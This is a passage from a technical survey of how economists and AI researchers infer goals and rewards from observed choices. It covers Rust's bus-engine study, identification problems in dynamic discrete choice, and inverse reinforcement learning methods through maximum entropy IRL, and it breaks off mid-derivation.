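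Dennis's weight on output has a standard error of 5.7, so it is not significantly different from zero. He suggests that the Federal Reserve has no output goal and reacts to output because high output today tends to raise inflation later. This is possible, and a fitted policy rule alone could not reveal it, because the rule does not separate the bank's goals from the variables it uses to forecast. But the standard error is so large that the data are also compatible with a substantial output goal. Shapiro and Wilson (2021) instead estimated the bank's goals from the sentiment that policymakers expressed in their internal meetings. They found that the bank's loss depended strongly on output growth and the stock market from 2000 to 2011. The two results may both be right, since they cover different periods and use different measures of output, but the meetings provided evidence about the bank's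 goals that the interest rate could not.

Dennis (2000), in *Steps Toward Identifying Central Bank Policy Preferences*, showed that a policy rule with a given number of free coefficients can identify at most that many weights, and those only up to scale. Researchers therefore usually assume that the cost contains no products of different misses, such as the inflation miss times the output miss. The free term in the tank's cost and the middle term in Park's were both products of this kind.

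### Almost any rule is optimal for something

Salemi's test could reject optimality because it allowed only quadratic costs and linear equations. Without such limits, optimality rules out very little. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice differentiable rule for accumulating capital is the optimal policy of some growth problem with a small enough discount factor.

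Write θ(x) for the capital that the rule prescribes for next period when capital is now x, and y for the capital that people actually choose. Any rule is optimal for people who care only about following it, with a payoff of −½(y − θ(x))². Economists would reject that payoff as artificial. They expect payoffs to rise with present capital, to fall as people set more aside, and to be concave, which means roughly that an average of two plans is at least as good as the average of their payoffs. But a theorist can add a further term:

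payoff = −½(y − θ(x))² + V(x) − γV(y).

Like the free term in the tank's cost, the added terms cannot affect behaviour, because after discounting they cancel from one period to the next and leave only V at the starting level of capital. The theorist can therefore choose a steeply rising, strongly concave V, which makes the payoff look like a conventional one. The discount factor matters because subtracting γV(y) makes the payoff less concave in y. If γ is small, the penalty for leaving the rule is curved enough to offset this.

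By the theorem, even a rule that is chaotic in the mathematical sense can be optimal. An example is θ(x) = 4x(1 − x), where x is capital as a fraction of its maximum. Starting from 0.30, capital goes to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09, and after seven periods it is at 0.87. If it had started at 0.301, it would be at 0.77 after seven periods. With γ = 0.01, one choice of V that makes this rule optimal is V(x) = 8x²(1 − x)² − 16x² + 110x.

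Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger extended the result in *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization* (1999) to every Lipschitz continuous rule. Such a rule may have corners, but there is some number L such that a difference between two levels of capital never grows by more than a factor of L in one period. One way to build the payoff resembles Afriat's construction for shoppers. Let V(x) = 2x − ½x² and, for each level of capital z, take the plane

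V(z) − γV(θ(z)) + V′(z)(x − z) − γV′(θ(z))(y − θ(z)).

The payoff from x and y is the height of the lowest plane at (x, y). It is concave because it is the minimum of a set of planes. The rule is optimal if, at each point (z, θ(z)), no other plane lies below the plane for z. That holds whenever γ is at most 1/L². The chaotic rule has L = 4, so a discount factor of 1/16 is small enough, but it values a payoff next year at only one sixteenth of the same payoff today.

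Many arbitrary savings rules can be optimal even for very patient people. If a rule never magnifies differences in capital, L is at most 1, and the construction works for every discount factor below 1. Learning that people are patient therefore rules out some wild behaviour but leaves a huge variety of ordinary savings rules, including rules that nobody would choose on purpose.

An economist must restrict the possible goals to learn more from assuming that people choose optimally. Kurz assumed that utility depends only on consumption and that the production function is known. Under these assumptions, people with more capital lose less utility by saving an extra unit, so next period's capital never falls as present capital rises. The chaotic rule violates this whenever capital is above one half. But if observed behaviour fails such a test, the economist cannot tell whether people chose badly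 or cared about something she left out, such as the capital itself.

She can also observe the same people under more than one policy. The 20% saving rate in the earlier example is consistent with a discount rate of 3%. Suppose the government introduced the tax on capital, and the saving rate eventually settled at 20% again. Savers would then earn 2.25% after tax, and no combination of a utility function of consumption and a fixed discount rate could explain their behaviour both before and after the tax.

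## Structural estimation of dynamic choices, 1974 to 2021

Sargent's firms could adjust their workforce by small amounts, but many decisions involve only a few distinct options, such as whether a worker retires or whether a bus company replaces an engine. Here too, economists treated departures from an optimal rule as responses to factors they could not observe. The frequency of these departures then measures how strongly people prefer one option to another.

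### Taste shocks and the logit choice rule

Daniel McFadden published the standard model in 1974. For the commuter who cares only about time, the short road is worth 8 and the long road 6.2. Each morning she also has temporary reasons to favour one road that an observer cannot see, such as a parcel to post on the way. The model represents these reasons by adding a random *taste shock* to the value of each road, and she takes the road with the higher total. The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

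Let the options have values Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and let S = e^(Q₁) + e^(Q₂) + …. The total for option i is below x if its shock is below x − Qᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that every total is below x:

exp(−e^(Q₁ − x)) × exp(−e^(Q₂ − x)) × … = exp(−S e^(−x)).

Option k wins with a total of x if its own total is x and all the others are lower. The probability density of that event is e^(Qₖ − x) exp(−S e^(−x)), and integrating it over all x gives

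probability of choosing k = e^(Qₖ) / S.

Under the *logit choice rule*, if the short road's utility exceeds the long road's by 1.8, the commuter takes the short road on 86% of mornings. An observer can recover that difference from how often she takes each road, because log(0.86/0.14) is about 1.8. If she never took the long road, he could conclude only that the difference was large.

As with lottery questions, the origin and scale of the values are arbitrary, so he learns only the difference in value between the roads, in units of the shocks' spread. The figure of 1.8 also depends on the assumption that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, and the same 86% would give a different number under another distribution.

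The first formula also shows that the highest total, like the shocks, follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log S. If the shocks are shifted by 0.577 so that they average zero, the best option is worth log S on average. For the commuter that is 8.15, slightly more than the value of the short road alone, because on some mornings the long road suits her better.

### Adding the future

When today's choice affects tomorrow's state, a person also has to weigh what comes next. Let r(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s before the shock, and let Q(s,a) be the value of that action including the future. (This Q is unrelated to the control engineers' matrix of weights.) Let V(s) be the value of being in state s before the day's shocks arrive. Then

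Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

where s′ is the next state. The first two lines form a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow. The usual version takes the value of the best action. This one takes the log of a sum of exponentials, because the shocks make it useful to have alternatives. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximum entropy methods in AI lead to the same equations.

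The equations hold only if each period's shock carries no information about later ones. A commuter with a week's worth of parcels to post would violate this condition, because the shock on one day would help predict the shock on the next.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The best-known use of these equations is Rust's (1987) *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for every bus whether to replace the engine. Operations researchers had long worked out the best replacement rules for given costs. Rust instead inferred the costs from Zurcher's decisions, which he called the "inverse" problem.

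Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. On average he replaced an engine after about five years and more than 200,000 miles. Without taste shocks, the best rule would be to replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. Zurcher's replacements ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, too widely to fit that rule.

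Rust counted random shocks among Zurcher's reasons for keeping or replacing an engine. A failed component might weigh against keeping it, and a workshop with no free bays might weigh against replacing it. Rust rejected the usual remedy of adding random errors to the optimal rule, because that assumes Zurcher optimises and also departs from the optimum at random.

The main analysis used 104 of the newer buses, with 8,156 monthly decisions and 60 replacements. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 steps of 5,000 miles. Before the shocks, the monthly rewards are

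keep: −0.001θx,  replace: −RC,

where θ measures how quickly running costs rise with mileage and RC is the cost of a replacement. Running costs include Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. The economist sets the cost at zero miles to 0, because choices reveal only differences.

Rust estimated from the odometers how fast mileage grows. Over all 104 buses, a bus stayed in the same step in 35% of months, moved up one in 64% and moved up two in about 1%. He assumed that Zurcher expected the same, just as Sargent had assumed that firms forecast wages correctly. He then found θ and RC with what he called a *nested fixed point algorithm*:

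1. Guess θ and RC.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for V at all 90 mileages. One way is to start with any 90 numbers, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results until they stop changing. The numbers that stay the same are the fixed point.
3. Use the logit rule to calculate the probability of each decision Zurcher made, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Change the guess and repeat until the product, known as the likelihood, is as large as possible.

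On an IBM personal computer, with about 16,000 monthly records, each guess took about four minutes. These are the results when γ is 0.9999 per month:

| Buses | Estimated RC | Estimated θ | Actual cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 1979 to 1983 | 11.73 | 4.83 | $9,499 |
| Bought 1975 | 10.08 | 2.29 | $7,513 |

The estimates are in units of the shocks' spread, so Rust needed Zurcher's repair bills to convert them into dollars. For the newer buses, the estimated replacement cost of 11.73 units corresponds to $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810. Rust reported that Zurcher expected monthly costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on these buses (the printed estimates imply about $3.91) and by $1.70 on the 1975 buses. The faster rise in costs explained why Zurcher replaced engines about 57,600 miles earlier on the newer buses, even though replacing them cost about 25% more.

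Rust tested the model's assumption that the shocks were independent from month to month. He found no strong evidence against independence for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but rejected it for the newer ones (p = 0.004). He suspected that some buses differed persistently from others in ways the model left out.

### A patient man or a myopic one

Rust estimated the model again with γ = 0 to test whether Zurcher ignored the future. If he did, he would replace an engine only when that month's running costs, allowing for the shocks, exceeded the full price of a replacement. With linear running costs, the version that gave weight to future costs fitted his decisions significantly better.

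*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) reran the analysis and found a mistake in how the original program sorted mileage into steps after a replacement. Correcting it hardly changed the test result. The p-value for all 104 buses went from 0.0004 to 0.0003.

The result depends much more on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line. Rust also tried other shapes. Here are the logarithms of the likelihood, where a higher number (closer to zero) means a better fit:

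| Shape of running costs | Patient (γ = 0.9999) | Myopic (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape | −261.6 | −261.6 |

As the cost function becomes more flexible, the advantage of the patient version disappears. A myopic Zurcher with suitable costs would have made the same decisions as a patient one.

Rust rejected the model in which Zurcher is myopic because it implied absurd running costs. For the newer buses, the linear version of that model implies that running costs rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with about $230 more if Zurcher is patient. Anyone who knows buses can reject the larger figure, but only by using knowledge that Zurcher's choices don't provide.

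Rust also needed Zurcher's help to choose among cost functions. There were few records beyond 300,000 miles, and in that range the cubic cost function implied a sharply rising replacement rate while the quadratic implied a falling one. Rust showed Zurcher the curves and asked which looked most like his own behaviour. Zurcher picked those that levelled off at 7% or 8% a month, which came from the linear and square-root cost functions.

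Rust used patient and myopic versions of the model, both with linear costs, to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace at other prices. Their predictions match at the price Zurcher paid for parts, $4,343 for a 1975 bus. The myopic version predicts more replacements than the patient one at low prices and fewer at high prices. Prices had barely changed during the study, so Rust could not tell from the records which version was right.

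### Hotz and Miller's shortcut

The nested algorithm becomes slow when there are many states. In *Everything I Know About Dynamic Discrete Choice*, Decker considers adding the age of the bus, also divided into 90 steps. That would turn 90 states into 8,100, and the matrix calculation in the inner loop would require about 700,000 times as much work.

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid solving the Bellman equation for every guess. Taking logs of the logit rule gives

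log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b),

so the observed frequencies of two actions give the difference between their values, including everything the person expects to follow. The same rule gives V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for every action.

This is especially simple for buses because a replaced engine starts again from zero miles, so the value of replacing is the same whatever the old mileage was. Differences in V between mileages can therefore be calculated from the replacement rates. Suppose Zurcher replaces 1% of engines a month at 100,000 miles and 4% at 250,000. The bus with the older engine is then worth log 4, or 1.39 units, less to him, which is about $1,100 at $810 a unit. Once the economist knows these differences, she can calculate the future part of each action's value from the frequencies and subtract it to find the monthly costs.

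The shortcut needs accurate frequencies. With 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage steps, at least 30 steps contain none, and the log of zero is minus infinity. Economists therefore smooth the frequencies first, which introduces other errors. Decker adds that the nested algorithm makes better use of small samples because it forces the choices in different states to be consistent. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later combined the two methods by using the estimated rewards to improve the frequencies and then repeating the shortcut.

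### One free number for every state

Hotz and Miller's equations also made it possible to say exactly how much choices reveal. Suppose an economist knows the choice probabilities π perfectly, along with γ, the distribution of the shocks and how actions lead to new states. Let v be any function of the state whatsoever, and define

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This reward fits the choices exactly. If v is substituted for V in the Bellman equation, the value of each action is r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)], which equals log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the probabilities add up to 1, the log of the sum of the exponentials of these values is v(s), so v solves the equation. The logit rule then gives back π(a|s).

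Every reward that fits has this form, because its own value function can serve as v. The last two terms are potential shaping, the same freedom that appeared in the water tank example and in Boldrin and Montrucchio's savings rules.

Rust stated in 1994 that choices do not in general identify the rewards in dynamic choice models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much an economist must assume to identify them. If she fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future rewards of one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the observed choices. If she changes any of these assumptions, a different set fits equally well.

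Even when the discount factor and the shocks are known, Zurcher's problem has 180 unknown rewards, one for each of two actions in 90 states. The records give one replacement rate per state, or 90 numbers, so 90 more restrictions are needed. Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at all 90 mileages, which gives 89 restrictions, and set running costs at zero miles to 0, which gives the last one. He also assumed that running costs are linear in mileage, which the data could have contradicted.

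The formula also explains why patience was so hard to detect. It works for every value of γ, including zero, so without restrictions on the rewards, any pattern of choices could come from either a patient person or a myopic one. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with making this observation in 1993.

### A trader who flips a coin

A case with two states shows what can go wrong. In state 1 a trader owns a market stall, and in state 2 she does not. Each month she can stay in her present state or switch, which means selling the stall if she has one and buying one if she doesn't. Her discount factor is 0.9. An economist observes that she stays half the time and switches half the time in both states. Since log ½ is −0.693, two choices of v give these rewards:

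| | v = (0, 0) | v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay (keep the stall) | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| State 1, switch (sell it) | −0.693 | 9.307 |
| State 2, stay (do without) | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| State 2, switch (buy one) | −0.693 | −9.693 |

In the first column, nothing matters to her. Adding 0.693 to every figure in the second column changes no choice and makes the column easier to understand. The stall then earns 1 a month, sells for 10 and costs 9 to buy. If she keeps it, she gets 1 now and a stall worth 10 next month, which is worth 9 today, so keeping it is exactly as good as selling it. If she buys one, she pays 9 for something worth 9. Only the taste shocks decide her choices, so she behaves as she does in the first column.

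Now suppose a legal problem voids every transfer, so switching no longer moves her from one state to the other, but the money still changes hands. If the first column is right, she goes on flipping coins. If the second is right, she sells 99.99% of the time when she owns a stall, because she can collect its price every month and still keep it. When she doesn't own one, she almost never buys, because she would pay and get nothing. The two rewards fit the same records perfectly but predict very different behavior after the change.

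Many economists would set the reward of staying to zero in both states and call it a normalisation. The formula then gives −0.693 + v(s) − 0.9v(s) = 0, so v is 6.93 in both states and the reward for switching is also zero. The economist would report that the trader is indifferent to owning a stall, but that result comes from assuming that a stall earns nothing. The records are just as consistent with a stall worth 10.

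In a one-off choice, setting one option's reward to zero does no harm, because only the difference between the options matters. But when actions lead to different states, setting an action's reward to zero in every state also imposes an assumption about how the states compare with one another.

Kang describes fixing one action's reward in this way as a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. For any set of choice probabilities, there is indeed a reward of this form that fits. But if the trader's stall actually earns 1 a month, the normalised reward is wrong and will give wrong predictions when the rules of the market change.

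### Predictions that survive normalisation

Economists often estimate rewards only to predict behaviour after a policy change. For some changes, every reward that fits the old choices gives the same prediction, so the normalisation is harmless. Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, showed in 2014 that this holds if a policy adds amounts fixed in advance to the rewards, but generally fails if the policy changes how actions lead to new states.

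Adding an amount g(s,a) to the reward leaves the terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)] in the formula unchanged, and these cannot affect behaviour as long as each action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. If each switch incurs a tax of 1, for example, both columns of the trader's table predict that she will switch in 27% of months instead of 50%. When transfers become void, the next state changes, so the terms no longer cancel and the predicted behaviour depends on the choice of v.

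Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, extended these results to almost any change an economist might study:

| Policy change | Do all fitting rewards agree on behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount to a reward | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states and the other actions' effects unchanged | Yes |
| Change one action's reward by a percentage | No |
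| Change how actions lead to new states | Only in special cases |
| Give one group another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Add an action | Only if its rewards and effects are suitable mixtures of those of existing actions |

Percentage changes cause trouble because their size depends on the level of a reward. Suppose the government offers to pay half the price of a stall. If a stall costs 9, the subsidy is worth 4.5, and the trader would buy in 92% of the months when she has no stall and sell in 89% of the months when she has one, so that she can collect the subsidy again. An economist who has normalised the price to zero would calculate a subsidy of zero and predict no response. For a fixed grant of 4.5, the economist would make the same prediction under either reward.

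Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same problem in a standard model of firms entering and leaving a market. Researchers seldom have data on a firm's running costs, entry cost or scrap value (what it recovers when it leaves), so they usually set one of these to zero. If they set running costs to zero, estimated profits are too high, and the estimated entry cost and scrap value must rise to match the observed behaviour. The model then exaggerates how often firms would enter and leave to collect a percentage subsidy. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can make the estimated entry cost negative, and the predicted change may be in the wrong direction.

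Even one of Rust's experiments falls into the unsafe category. If higher wages raised the cost of replacing an engine by 10%, the effect on Zurcher's decisions would not be identified without Rust's assumptions about costs. Those assumptions may well be reasonable for buses, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that replacement costs could vary with mileage, for example because a worn engine resells for less.

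Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested such assumptions on data from American farmland. Paul Scott had modelled farmers' decisions to plant crops or leave land unplanted, setting some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a direct measure of the value of being in each state. These prices supply the missing v, just as the price of a stall would in the trader's case. With this added data, they rejected Scott's assumption that those switching costs were zero. The model predicted the same long-run response of planting to crop returns with or without that assumption. But the two versions predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, and in some cases the responses went in opposite directions.

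Knowing how people will behave is not always enough to know whether they will be better off. For a fixed addition to rewards, every reward that fits the data predicts the same choices and the same change in V. For other changes, the rewards that fit can predict the same choices but different changes in V. When these predictions differ, an economist can still report their range, much as Varian did for shoppers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops that approach.

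### Evidence of patience

All these results take the discount factor as given. To estimate it, an economist needs something that changes a person's future without changing her present rewards. If Zurcher had heard that engines would cost more next year, a rush of early replacements would have shown that he looked ahead.

The fixed grant of 4.5 for buying a stall works in the same way. It does not change what an owner gets today from keeping or selling, so a completely myopic owner still sells half the time. An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 sells 89% of the time, because selling makes her eligible for the next grant. If the economist is sure that the grant affects owners only through their future payoffs, she can infer the discount factor from how often they sell.

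Magnac and Thesmar proved a result of this kind, but their condition is hard to check in practice. It requires two states in which the difference in value between two plans is the same. One plan takes some action now and the reference action next period, while the other takes the reference action in both periods. Both plans then continue optimally. Because the difference includes future rewards, economists can rarely point to a fact about the world that would make it the same in both states.

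Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) used conditions on present rewards alone, as in the grant example. They showed that each condition gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation can have more than one solution, so the data may leave a few possible discount factors instead of one.

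## Inverse reinforcement learning in AI, 1998 to 2010

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a reward that researchers normally choose. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), a three-page abstract for a learning theory conference, proposed inferring the reward from observed behaviour instead.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates Russell's problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment.

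Russell had two main uses in mind. One was to explain the behavior of animals and people, and his references include studies of foraging bees and of horses changing from a trot to a gallop, and work by Keeney and Raiffa, by Sargent, and by Rust. The other was to let machines learn a task from an expert, who may know that speed and safety both matter but not be able to say how much each matters.

Observing the agent in varied circumstances would have reduced the ambiguity between goals, and a record of what it senses would have given some evidence about its beliefs. Ramachandran and Amir then restate the problem in terms of Markov decision processes, where the observer knows only the agent's policy and how actions lead to new states. This version has one environment, which the agent knows as well as the observer does, so the agent cannot wrongly believe that a road is closed. The main algorithms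 of the next decade solved this narrower problem.

### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

An important result about the ambiguity came from research on how to train programs faster. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a program towards its goal, but the bonuses can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Suppose each step loses 1 point and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 points. A lap of 20 steps, half of them towards the goal, then earns 10 points, so the cyclist scores more by circling forever than by reaching the goal.

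Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is potential shaping. Over a whole journey the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and with γ below 1 and finitely many states, the first part shrinks to nothing. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the best. In the cyclist's case, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal also takes away 3 for each step back, so a lap costs 20 again. (There is no discounting in this example, but a lap ends where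 it began, so the terms still cancel.)

The free term in the water tank's cost works the same way, with a rate of change instead of a difference. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make the program's policy worse unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Shaping stays harmless in a new environment only if the bonus depends on where the agent actually ends up. If a legal problem voids the market trader's sale and the buyer keeps his money, she earns another month's income from the stall, and the extra rewards still cancel. Her behaviour changed in the earlier example because she was rewarded for selling whether or not the stall changed hands.

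### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In 2000 Ng and Russell described every reward that could explain a known policy in a known environment. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the policy always chooses action 1, let P₁ be the table of probabilities that action 1 leads from each state to each other state, and let Pₐ be the same table for another action a. Write R for the list of rewards and V for the list of values under the policy. Then

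V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from here. Today's reward is the same whatever the agent does, so action 1 is best exactly when it leads to states that are at least as valuable on average, which means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The zero reward always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left side zero. Requiring action 1 to be strictly better excludes it, but if some reward meets that requirement, so does any positive multiple of it.

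Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards with a linear programme. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the programme finds the reward that maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. A limit on the size of each state's reward keeps this gap from growing without bound, and a penalty on the total size of the rewards favours solutions in which most states have zero reward.

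Suppose a woman can spend each day in a park or a library, and always goes to the park. With γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to R(park) ≥ R(library), and the total margin is 1.8 × [R(park) − R(library)]. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is λ times their total size, the programme has two possible answers:

| Penalty λ | R(park) | R(library) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | 1 | −1 |
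| Above 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The programme's answer is either that she loves the park and hates the library as much as the limits allow, or that she doesn't care about either. It is never that she likes both and slightly prefers the park, although that fits her behaviour equally well. The margin picks out one reward but provides no evidence that this reward is hers.

Ng and Russell tested their methods on three small problems, and Shaz-5 later repeated the tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. In the first, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach the far corner, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. In the second, a car must reach the top of a hill, and the third is a continuous version of the grid. The recovered rewards resembled the true ones. But the grid's true reward was in a single corner, the kind of reward the penalty favours, so the method could easily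 do worse on tasks with many small rewards.

The second and third problems have infinitely many states. In both, the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a state such as the car's position. When the observer has only sample journeys instead of a full policy, the algorithm finds weights that make the expert score higher than a set of other policies, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats.

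### Matching an expert without finding the reward

In the 1960s, Obermayer and Muckler described designers who tried one cost function after another until they liked the resulting controller. Abbeel and Ng (2004) reported in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that engineers still chose reward functions this way. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They proposed learning it from an expert, and found that they could match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's true reward function.

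"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The policy's value is then w·μ(π). If a program's policy has the same expected totals as the expert's, it has the same value, whatever the weights are.

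A simple version of their algorithm searches for such a program in these steps:

1. Choose any policy and calculate its feature totals. Call these the current totals.
2. Subtract the current totals from the expert's, and use the differences as reward weights. Features that the expert collects more of get positive weights.
3. Stop if the differences are small enough.
4. Find the best policy for these weights and calculate its feature totals.
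5. Mix the new policy with the earlier ones to get as close as possible to the expert's totals, make the result the current totals, and return to step 2.

A mixture here means choosing one of the policies at random at the start and following it throughout. When the distance between the mixture's feature totals and the expert's falls to ε, the mixture's value is within ε of the expert's for every reward whose weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always reaches this distance, in a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

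The guarantee compares the program with the expert, so it holds even if the expert is not optimal, but a poor expert may produce a poor program. It requires a model of the environment, a way to find the best policy for any given weights, and features that capture everything the expert cares about. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, the loss is also slight.

Finally, the observer needs enough demonstrations to estimate the expert's totals. With k features, it is enough to have

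2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

of them for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and a loss of at most a tenth of the highest possible value, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations.

In the driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car along a three-lane motorway, faster than all the other cars. He gave one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, some of them very bad. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, or the side on which it had left the road, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then picked a policy by looking at the results.

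| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, program | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

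The program reproduced every style, and some of the weights are sensible. The last two drivers crashed equally often, but the one who was merely ignoring other cars has a collision weight close to zero. Other weights are less plausible. The same driver has weights of −0.28 on the left lane and −0.51 on the right, although he never drove in either and had no reason to prefer one to the other. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

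They had argued for learning rewards because rewards are more robust and transferable than policies, but their guarantee applies only in the environment where the expert demonstrated the task. In a second experiment, on a grid of 16,384 squares, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than programs that copied the expert's actions directly. Assuming that a simple reward exists can therefore save a lot of data, even when the inferred reward is wrong.

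### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir thought it a mistake to look for a single answer. In their example an agent keeps returning to a state from which chance takes it to one of three places, and a high reward at any of the three would explain this. They start with a prior probability for each possible reward and update it by Bayes' rule after each action they observe. The probability that the agent chooses action a in state s is proportional to

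exp(αQ*(s,a)),

where Q* is the value of the action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and α expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. One mistake therefore makes a reward less likely without ruling it out.

Suppose an observer thinks the commuter who takes the long road is equally likely to enjoy the view or to dislike traffic, and sets α to 1. If she enjoys the view, the long road is worth 2 more to her and she would take it on 88% of mornings. If she dislikes traffic, it is worth 1.2 more and she would take it on 77%. If she takes the long road 30 mornings in a row, the observer will be 98% sure she enjoys the view.

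Yet nothing he has seen shows whether she enjoys the view. He has learned only that her preference is strong, and he had assumed that people who enjoy the view have the stronger preference. If he had assumed a penalty of 3.8 for traffic instead of 3, both explanations would predict 88%, and he would stay at even odds no matter how many of her choices he saw. The probabilities are better than a single answer, but they depend on which rewards the observer considers and how he thinks people make mistakes.

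Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the earlier method gives the most probable reward under a *Laplace prior*, which peaks sharply at zero. Its preference for small rewards is therefore a belief about the agent held before observing the agent's behavior.

A program that has to act on these probabilities can average the possible rewards and find the best policy for the average. This works because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, so its average value over the possible rewards equals its value under the average reward.

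In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, and its policies performed better. The simulated experts were imperfect, though, which favours a method that allows for mistakes. Gleave and Toyer (2022) report in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian methods had so far worked only in fairly simple environments.

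### Maximum entropy and Pittsburgh's taxis

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected that Abbeel and Ng's method leaves both the reward and the program's behaviour ambiguous. If a driver uses 5 miles of motorway on every trip, a program can match her average by using 10 miles on half its trips and none on the rest.

Their solution was to choose the probabilities that match the driver's feature totals and are otherwise as spread out as possible. *Entropy* measures the spread. If route i has probability pᵢ and feature totals fᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. To maximise it while keeping the average totals equal to the driver's and the probabilities adding up to 1, introduce a multiplier for each condition, θ for the totals and c for the sum. Setting the derivative for pᵢ to zero gives

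−log pᵢ − 1 + θ·fᵢ + c = 0,

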